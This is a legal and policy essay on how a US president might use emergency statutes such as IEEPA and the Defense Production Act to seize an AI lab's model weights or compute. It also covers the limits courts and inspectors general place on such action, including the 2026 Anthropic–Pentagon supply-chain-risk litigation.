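A company-financed project needs a company willing to take part. If a lab refused, a president could declare an emergency and order it to cooperate. Whether the lab would have to obey depends on the source of the president's authority to give the order.

### Inherent and delegated power

Presidents claim some emergency powers, called inherent powers, directly from the Constitution, which puts them in charge of the executive branch and the armed forces. At the start of the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and spent money Congress hadn't granted, on his own authority. Congress delegates other powers to the president by statute. Franklin Roosevelt relied on a First World War law when he closed every bank in the country in March 1933. Rozenshtein notes that courts have usually deferred to presidents who used either kind of power in a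 crisis.

The best-known exception began in April 1952, during the Korean War, when Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. Two statutes let presidents take private property, but Truman's lawyers conceded that he hadn't met the statutes' conditions. Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants to prevent strikes. The companies sued, and within eight weeks of the seizure the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He returned the mills immediately.

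Judges now rely less on the main opinion in *Youngstown* than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and everything Congress can give him.
- If Congress has said nothing, he is in a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances.
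- If Congress has forbidden the action, even by implication, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. He also suspected that the framers had left general emergency powers out of the Constitution because such powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

### Five statutes

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare a national emergency whenever he decides that one exists. The act doesn't define the term. A declaration lets him use more than a hundred powers, all of them in other statutes, but he must name the ones he is using. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by passing a joint resolution, which he can veto. The original act let Congress do this without his signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such arrangements unconstitutional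 in 1983.

Most declared emergencies rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). As the Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. He can then block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. These powers last as long as the emergency.

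The president can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 without an emergency. Title I lets him make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders whenever he thinks this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense until the act became a general tool for intervening in the economy.

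Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. The latest renewal, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the deadline from September 30 to December 11, 2026. Trump signed it as part of a stopgap spending law, according to the American Public Power Association. A few provisions are permanent, including one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying an order that later proves invalid.

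Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. He can do the same to wire networks, which probably include much of the internet, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, and his control must end within six months after the war or threat ends.

The Insurrection Act, which dates from 1807, lets a president use troops inside the country. He can act at a state's request, or on his own if rebellion or violence makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He must first order the people involved to disperse. The act sets no time limit on a deployment and doesn't require him to ask Congress.

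### Taking a lab's model and computers

Suppose a lab declines to join a government project. The president declares an emergency over a rival country's AI program and orders the lab to give the Energy Department a copy of its best model's weights. He also orders the cloud company that runs the lab's data centers to reserve 80 percent of the lab's computing power for the government.

The emergency declaration doesn't authorize either order, so the president needs one of the other statutes. Government lawyers might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), arguing that the lab's foreign shareholders have an interest in its property. But IEEPA has a separate confiscation clause, added in 2001, that applies only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only to the property of foreigners who took part or helped. Since Congress set such narrow conditions for taking an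 enemy's property, the act's general wording is unlikely to let a president take an American company's.

Section 706 of the Communications Act might let the president cut the lab's network connections in a war, but it has no provision for taking a model. The Insurrection Act could supply soldiers, but a company that challenges the government in court is not in rebellion, and the act wouldn't give the government a right to the weights. A Lawfare analysis of whether a president could force labs to submit their models for vetting similarly sets aside IEEPA and the Communications Act and focuses on the Defense Production Act.

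The Defense Production Act supports the order for computing power fairly well. The cloud company already sells computing to anyone who pays, so the government would be ordering an ordinary product and taking priority over other customers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the act lets a president obtain AI chips, though it had in mind a public cloud, not a state monopoly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that a president could claim so much computing power that nobody outside the state project could train a frontier model. It adds that the act's wording seems to permit this, but that lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice.

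Before a president uses Title I of the Defense Production Act to control the general distribution of a material, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats this finding as a condition for any use of Title I, but on a narrower reading, an order to one cloud company wouldn't need it. Under either reading, a president could probably make the finding for advanced AI chips.

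The legal case for ordering a lab to hand over its model's weights is much weaker. The government could argue that a model is a product, and that the Defense Production Act covers products and the technical information needed to use them. The lab would reply that it sells answers from the model and has never sold the model itself. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in two years. But the executive branch wrote those rules, and in some cases the department can direct a company to accept the order anyway.

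Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the government's power under the act depends on what exactly it demands, because Congress wrote the act with steel mills in mind and its ambiguities help both sides. There is little precedent for making a lab deliver a model. When Biden used the act in 2023 to make labs report on their most powerful models, he relied on Title VII, which covers gathering information, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) points out. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers in private practice, consider the allocation power largely untested since the Korean War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, but Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week.

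Some lawyers who favor using the Defense Production Act (DPA) for AI would still hold back its strongest powers. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the act one of the most important potential tools for governing AI but suggests that it might be best to save the allocation power for an emergency.

The legislative history favors the lab, because the original Defense Production Act also let presidents requisition property and Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A lab could therefore argue that an order for its weights amounts to a requisition, which would put the president in Jackson's third category. The government could answer that Congress dropped the power because the Korean War was ending, and that letting a power expire isn't the same as forbidding its use. That would move the order into the zone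 of twilight. The order for computing power would stay in the first category as long as the act was in force.

The government could also try the Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the two laws whose conditions Truman failed to meet. It still lets a president order military supplies from a company and take over its plant if the company refuses. The act covers only supplies that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, and a court would have to accept that a trained model counts as "articles or materials". A president who already had an appropriation for a military AI system would have a better case than one trying to avoid Congress.

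If the seizure order stood, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair value for anything it took. In *Youngstown*, Justice William O. Douglas gave this as a reason that only Congress could authorize a seizure, since only Congress could raise the money. But in 1956 Congress created a permanent fund to pay court judgments against the government. If the lab sued and won, the government could pay it from that fund without a new vote in Congress, so a seizure could avoid congressional control of funding almost as well as a gift from the lab.

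A court victory might also come too late to help the lab. Truman could return the steel mills he had seized because a mill can't be copied. A judge could order the Energy Department to delete its copy of the weights, but officials might have made other copies or used the model to train a new one, and the lab would have trouble proving that they had.

Seizing a lab would not necessarily give the president a working project, however. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), by a former engineer at a frontier lab, argues that the wording of the Defense Production Act matters less than whether a determined government could keep a seized lab functioning. Steelworkers make much the same steel whoever owns the mill, but a seized lab could lose many of the researchers it needs to build its next model, because they could quit. The government could still run the existing model if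 it had the weights and enough computers. If AI could do the research too, the government would need far fewer researchers.

### Whether AI would make emergencies permanent

A president who needs one lab's model only once could use these powers and then give them up. Rozenshtein worries that AI would remove the reason to give them up. He argues that the real limit on emergency powers was that emergencies were rare and temporary, and that AI will keep giving foreign attackers new ways to threaten the country.

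In his example, a foreign power uses AI to attack American infrastructure such as the electrical grid, banks or water treatment plants. Within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and his inherent authority. AI systems begin monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but the government leaves the surveillance running, and each new attack gives it a reason to add more.

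Legal emergencies were already close to permanent before AI, so the argument's history is only partly right. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 in force in October 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. Congress has used the National Emergencies Act to end only one emergency, the one over Covid-19. Joe Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself. When both houses voted in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, he vetoed the resolution, and Congress failed to override him.

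Most of these emergencies have done little to ordinary Americans, because they authorize sanctions on foreigners. How long an emergency lasts therefore matters less than what the president does with it. Barack Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, and later presidents renewed it, but they used it mainly to freeze hackers' assets. After an attack on the grid, a president might not need a new declaration, but he would need a legal basis for monitoring everyone's internet traffic, and none of the five statutes clearly supplies one.

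Congress has regulated surveillance in detail. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and the wiretap laws usually require a court order before the government can read Americans' messages. A president who ignored those laws would be in Jackson's third category. George W. Bush largely ignored them after September 11, and the secrecy of his program kept it out of court for years. So an attack like the one Rozenshtein describes could lead to prolonged surveillance, even though the emergency statutes wouldn't make it legal.

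Emergency programs can also end, though it may take years. Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, 14 years after the collection began.

AI also may not give attackers a lasting advantage. A model that finds a flaw in a power station's software can help the station's engineers fix it. Defenders may still fall behind, because a utility can take years to replace old equipment while an attacker needs only one opening. If so, the country could face frequent attacks for a decade or more. But Congress would know about the problem and have time to legislate for it, which weakens the case for leaving the response to the president alone.

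Rozenshtein suggests that the president's own AI may come to decide what counts as an emergency. Presidents have always relied on their own agencies to assess threats, but members of Congress could consult outside experts. If a merged project held the only model able to judge whether an attack was under way, Congress would have no comparable outside source to consult.

### The emergency tariffs

The strongest recent evidence that courts do not automatically defer to the president on emergencies comes from trade. Soon after returning to office in 2025, Trump declared separate emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

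On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) doesn't authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that they "cannot bear such weight". The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and no president had read IEEPA as authorizing tariffs in its first half century.

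Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They found no exception for emergencies. That would help a lab fighting to keep its weights, since it would be hard to read a power to nationalize superhuman AI into a law about defense contracts. But the rule about emergencies doesn't have a majority behind it, because only those three justices joined that part of the opinion. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

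The ruling concerned what a president may do in an emergency and left his power to declare one almost untouched. The justices didn't decide whether a trade deficit that had lasted for decades was "unusual and extraordinary". The decision came about a year after the first tariffs, by which time the government had collected more than $130 billion. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Trump imposed replacement tariffs within hours of the ruling under a different law, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends them, so he lost some power even though the tariffs continued.

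The Supreme Court's decision on IEEPA tariffs left presidents their express power under the act to "prohibit" imports, so it may protect less than some of its admirers think. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* imagines a future president who uses IEEPA to ban imports of gasoline cars, and argues that a ruling for Trump would have given her a clear roadmap. She could still attempt the ban after the decision, though she might lose under the major questions doctrine if a majority applied it. This matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. A president who couldn't seize a lab's weights might still threaten to keep new chips from reaching it.

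### Letting emergencies lapse

Several proposals would end emergencies unless Congress voted to continue them. Rozenshtein mentions limits of 30 or 60 days. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2019 that would have ended most emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them, and then required a new vote every year.

Ending an emergency over a president's objection now takes two-thirds of both houses. If emergencies expired after 30 days unless both houses approved them, either house could end one by declining to vote for it. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 are far short of two-thirds, but they would have enough votes to let an emergency expire. A president could still do a great deal in 30 days, including copying a lab's model weights, and he would probably veto the reform.

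Lee's bill also exempted emergencies that rely on IEEPA, because members of both parties want sanctions on countries such as Iran to continue without a yearly fight. That exemption would cover many of the orders in Rozenshtein's example. A better limit might exempt sanctions on foreigners but not orders to American companies or surveillance of Americans.

The House is considering a different limit for the Defense Production Act. A bill that the Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would extend the act to September 2031 but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. This condition is weak on its own because a president can declare a national emergency himself, as the president had already done in the case of the reluctant lab. It would be a real restriction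 if combined with a 30-day limit on emergencies.

The Defense Production Act's history suggests that an expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious debate. Congress last extended the act in one sentence of a long bill, between provisions on a food-aid program and fees for regulating chemicals. The House passed the bill 370–48. Members could have used the deadline to ask what a president may demand from an AI lab, but refusing to renew the act would also have held up money for the rest of the government.

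## Judicial review

If the government seized a lab's model, the lab would probably sue, as the steel companies did in 1952. To restrain the executive, a court needs a plaintiff with the right to sue, evidence of what happened, a legal standard to apply and officials who will obey the ruling. A secret AI project could deprive the court of any of these.

### Who can sue

Standing is the right to bring a case. To have it, a plaintiff must show that the defendant has injured them, or is about to, and that a court order would probably help. Believing that the government is breaking the law isn't enough.

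Secrecy makes an injury hard to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They often spoke with people the government was likely to be monitoring, but only the government knew whether it had intercepted those conversations, and it didn't have to tell them. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing, because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their conversations or was certain to do so soon.

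About three months later, Snowden's leaks about the phone records program began, and they included a secret court order to Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the government had its records. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York let the ACLU's lawsuit go ahead and ruled that Congress had never authorized the collection. Without the leak, the ACLU would probably have failed for the same reason as Amnesty International.

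If officials used a government AI system to search a senator's email, the senator couldn't sue until he learned of it. Other senators who found out couldn't easily sue in his place, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that individual members usually have no standing to sue over an injury to Congress as a whole.

### Evidence and state secrets

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the state secrets privilege applies when there is a reasonable danger that disclosing evidence would harm national security. An Air Force bomber had crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The justices let the Air Force withhold the report and did not read it themselves. When it became public decades later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance but gave almost no information about the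 equipment.

A case can continue if the plaintiff has enough evidence that isn't secret. If not, the judge may have to dismiss it, even if the plaintiff is right. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors and the Navy each blamed the other for the failure of a stealth aircraft program. The contractors couldn't present their defense without revealing secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they were, and neither could recover money from the other. A similar result in a dispute over a classified AI contract would favor whoever already held the model's weights.

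Judges can handle classified material when Congress sets up a process for it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for example, reads classified applications every week. But it usually hears only from the government, so it may not learn that an application is wrong.

### Questions judges won't decide

Under the political question doctrine, courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or that judges have no legal standard for deciding. In 1998 Bill Clinton ordered a missile strike on a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which he linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the case because judges would have had to decide whether a military attack was justified. Courts would probably treat an AI cyberattack on a foreign country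 the same way.

Under the doctrine, judges can still interpret statutes, even in foreign affairs, so the strength of judicial review depends largely on how Congress writes the law. A judge would have a clear test to apply if a statute forbade officials to use the project's AI to search Americans' messages without a warrant, but little to apply if it told them only to use the AI "responsibly".

Even when judges hear a national security case, they often defer to officials, who know more about the threat and work for a president who answers to voters. In a case about AI, judges could end up deferring on nearly everything in dispute, because they can't easily check a claim about what a model might do.

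### Orders and immunity

If an official disobeys a court order, a judge can hold the official in contempt and impose a fine or jail. But the marshals who enforce court orders are part of the Justice Department, which reports to the president. In April 2025 a judge in Washington found probable cause to hold officials in contempt for flying migrants to a prison in El Salvador despite his order. Appeals then delayed the inquiry for months.

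Courts also have limited power to punish a president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers, such as the power to pardon. He has at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts and none for private ones. Judges may not consider his motives when deciding which acts are official, so an order to a military or intelligence system would usually look official even if he gave it to hurt a rival. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who had Navy commandos assassinate an opponent would be immune, and Chief Justice John Roberts accused the dissenters of fear-mongering.

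A president's immunity from prosecution doesn't prevent judges from blocking his policies, which they normally do by giving orders to his subordinates. In *Youngstown*, for example, the defendant was Truman's commerce secretary. Subordinates don't share the president's immunity, though he can pardon them for federal crimes.

Automation could make this approach much less useful. If a president typed instructions into the system himself, there might be no subordinate to restrain or prosecute. A judge could still order the people running the data center to shut it down, but she would first have to know that the system needed to be stopped, and those people might not know what it was doing.

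### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most important test so far of how courts treat a lab that refuses the government. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. It banned two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and couldn't alter the model or shut it down once it was running there.

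In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. If he was right about surveillance, a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

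On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

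Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and signed a formal determination on March 3. The reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who called Anthropic a "hostile party". On March 4 Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

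### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. The older one covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that any person will "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in San Francisco. The San Francisco case, before Judge Rita Lin, covered the designation under the older law and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

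| Date in 2026 | Days after March 3 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | 23 | San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the older-law designation and both announcements |
| April 8 | 36 | D.C. Circuit | Leaves the 2018-law designation in force during the case |
| August 27 | 177 | San Francisco | Rules the older-law designation and both announcements unlawful |
| September 25 | 206 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the 2018-law designation, 2–1 |

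### The San Francisco rulings

In granting the March injunction, Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, as Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* reported. By August she had the government's full record and thought it was thin. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. After Anthropic's staff testified that this was impossible, the government stopped relying on the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Michael didn't explain in his memo why those tests would miss the tampering.

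Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. Michael's memo said the risk had grown when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and "ideology". Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic a hearing, misread the older law and given false reasons for their decision. She rejected the national security justification as "empty", reasoning that officials who really feared sabotage wouldn't have kept negotiating a contract.

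Clay Calvert of the conservative American Enterprise Institute took a similar view in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), criticizing officials who make flimsy security allegations against businesses.

Lin didn't rule for Anthropic on everything. She accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked. She also rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to drop the company, because Anthropic had barely argued it. That claim bore most directly on presidential power, so the decision is a stronger precedent on free speech than on the separation of powers.

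### The D.C. Circuit

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. In April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

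In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. He read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so the government didn't have to show a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, quotes him saying that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks and forbids others by contract, and Katsas thought either could leave the military without a tool it needed. He called this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

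Katsas also answered the argument that Anthropic couldn't reach a model the Pentagon already had, writing that the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too. He cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he didn't object.

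The two courts disagreed most directly about free speech. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept giving it work, including a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Hegseth acted only when negotiations failed. The majority, in an opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". That timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general views didn't provoke Hegseth, but weaker evidence that Amodei's public refusal on February 26 didn't. The refusal was both a contract decision and a criticism of the government, and Hegseth retaliated the next day.

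Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and didn't reach the free speech question. She thought the law covered only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because it lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

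Henderson's reading seems better. Many software licenses forbid some uses, so if refusing permission counts as manipulation, a defense secretary could threaten almost any supplier whose license blocked a use he wanted. Katsas was right that a commander needs software that works, whatever its maker's motives. But the Pentagon could have met that need by buying another model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

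The decision also makes it easier for officials to act before explaining why. Hegseth skipped the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires, claiming urgency. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic got the government's evidence on March 19, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on June 3.

The majority deferred mainly because of democratic accountability. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government, argued similarly that publicly accountable officials, not vendors, should decide how to conduct a war. Amodei had said much the same about military decisions. The principle supports the Pentagon's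 right to choose its tools, but it doesn't establish how far officials may go in punishing a supplier that refuses.

The opacity of AI also helped the government. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", and she and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability helped justify treating it as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin, by contrast, had reasoned that every advanced model is a black box, so this couldn't explain why the government had singled out Anthropic's.

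The two rulings don't formally conflict, because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court has overturned three major panel rulings for the executive since 2018, and on November 20 Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also likely to appeal Lin's August ruling.

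### Anthropic's government work during the lawsuits

The Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security ordered an end to the use of Claude within days of Trump's announcement, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told contractors to pause work that relied on it. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it.

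Lin's March injunction stopped officials from enforcing the wider ban but didn't require any agency to buy Claude. The government complied for more than five months, and some of Anthropic's work recovered. In April senior White House officials discussed how to work with the company on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it. The Pentagon was telling another court at the time that Anthropic was a security risk.

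The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. After one of Lin's rulings, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct, because her ruling didn't cover that designation, although the announcement sounded like defiance.

It is less clear how much Pentagon work Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts hadn't ended yet. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. If they met that deadline, they finished about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so a victory for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the removal.

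### If the lab had belonged to the government

Anthropic could sue because it was independent. It had its own lawyers and many customers outside the government, and Hegseth couldn't fire Amodei. It also easily proved its injury, because Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures against it on social media.

Suppose instead that Claude had belonged to a state-run project, and its director had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. The president could have fired him without designating anybody a supply chain risk. The director might have sued over his dismissal, but after *Slaughter* he would probably have lost. His disapproval of the surveillance would not have given him standing to challenge it. The people under surveillance would have had standing, but they might never have found out that they were being watched.

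A private lab under government direction would still have the right to sue but might not want to. It could depend on the Pentagon for most of its revenue, and its directors might worry more about losing the contract than about how officials used the model. If it did sue, the contract and the emails between the two sides might be classified. Lin used emails like these to show that the government's fears weren't genuine. She also learned from Anthropic's engineers, who were able to testify, that the Pentagon's claim about disabling Claude was wrong. In a merged project, those engineers would work for the defendant or need its permission to testify.

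Although the lawsuits had an independent plaintiff and public facts, the courts decided only what the government could do to a company that refused to help with mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for those purposes. Lin's ruling gives such a company some protection, but it doesn't stop officials from finding another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

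## Inspectors general, auditors and whistleblowers

A merged project would have no independent lab whose engineers could contradict officials in court, so evidence of abuse would have to come from inside the government. Congress created inspectors general to look for such evidence and gave intelligence employees a legal way to report abuse.

### Access and reports

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 in response to Watergate. Federal statutes now provide for more than 70 inspectors general, and the president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's consent, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

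The inspector general of the intelligence community would matter most if the director of national intelligence ran the AI project. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the president must choose this official without regard to party. The inspector general works under the director's general supervision but can see all records of the director's programs and question any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors. The inspector general could therefore interview a lab's engineers if the lab worked for the project under contract. High classification alone does not justify refusing access. The office can subpoena a company's records, but not an intelligence agency's.

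The main power of inspectors general is to report problems to other people, because they can't order anyone to stop doing something. Twice a year they report on the problems they have found, and the agency's head has 30 days to send the report to Congress unedited. For an especially serious problem, the deadline is seven days.

Only the president can remove a presidentially appointed inspector general. In his first term, Trump dismissed several, citing only a loss of confidence, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. The law already required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice. In 2022, Congress responded to the dismissals by also requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons", but it didn't specify which reasons are sufficient.

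### Stopping an inquiry

The defense secretary can bar the Pentagon's inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry if he decides that national security requires it. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* gives him this power over inquiries that need information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. An inquiry into an AI system for cyber operations would easily qualify. The director of national intelligence has a similar power over the intelligence community's inspector general.

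The director must give the intelligence committees his reasons within seven days, and the inspector general can send them comments. At the Pentagon, the inspector general has 30 days to tell Congress that the secretary has intervened, and the secretary then has another 30 to explain. Congress might therefore wait 60 days to learn why he stopped an inquiry. The committees cannot overrule the decision in either case.

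Agency heads have rarely used these powers. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) reports one instance, based on inquiries to the inspectors general at seven agencies whose heads could stop their work. In January 1998 the attorney general delayed a report on how the Justice Department had handled allegations about the CIA, the Contras and crack cocaine, because publication would have exposed a drug investigation. She lifted the order when the investigation ended that July, and the inspector general published the report unchanged. The Energy Department, which might house a national AI project, wasn't among the seven agencies.

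The Department of Homeland Security has recently shown more interest in its version of the power. In February 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth complained to the secretary, Kristi Noem, that the department's top lawyer had "reminded" the inspector general's staff of it. A spokeswoman replied that the law had applied to earlier secretaries "for decades without controversy", according to TheBlaze's *Democrat senator rages when Noem dares to enforce the law*. The lack of controversy may be because they hadn't used the power. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress in March that no secretary had ever notified him of using it. But Noem had recently asked him for a list of all his pending work, including criminal investigations, so that she could consider ending some of it.

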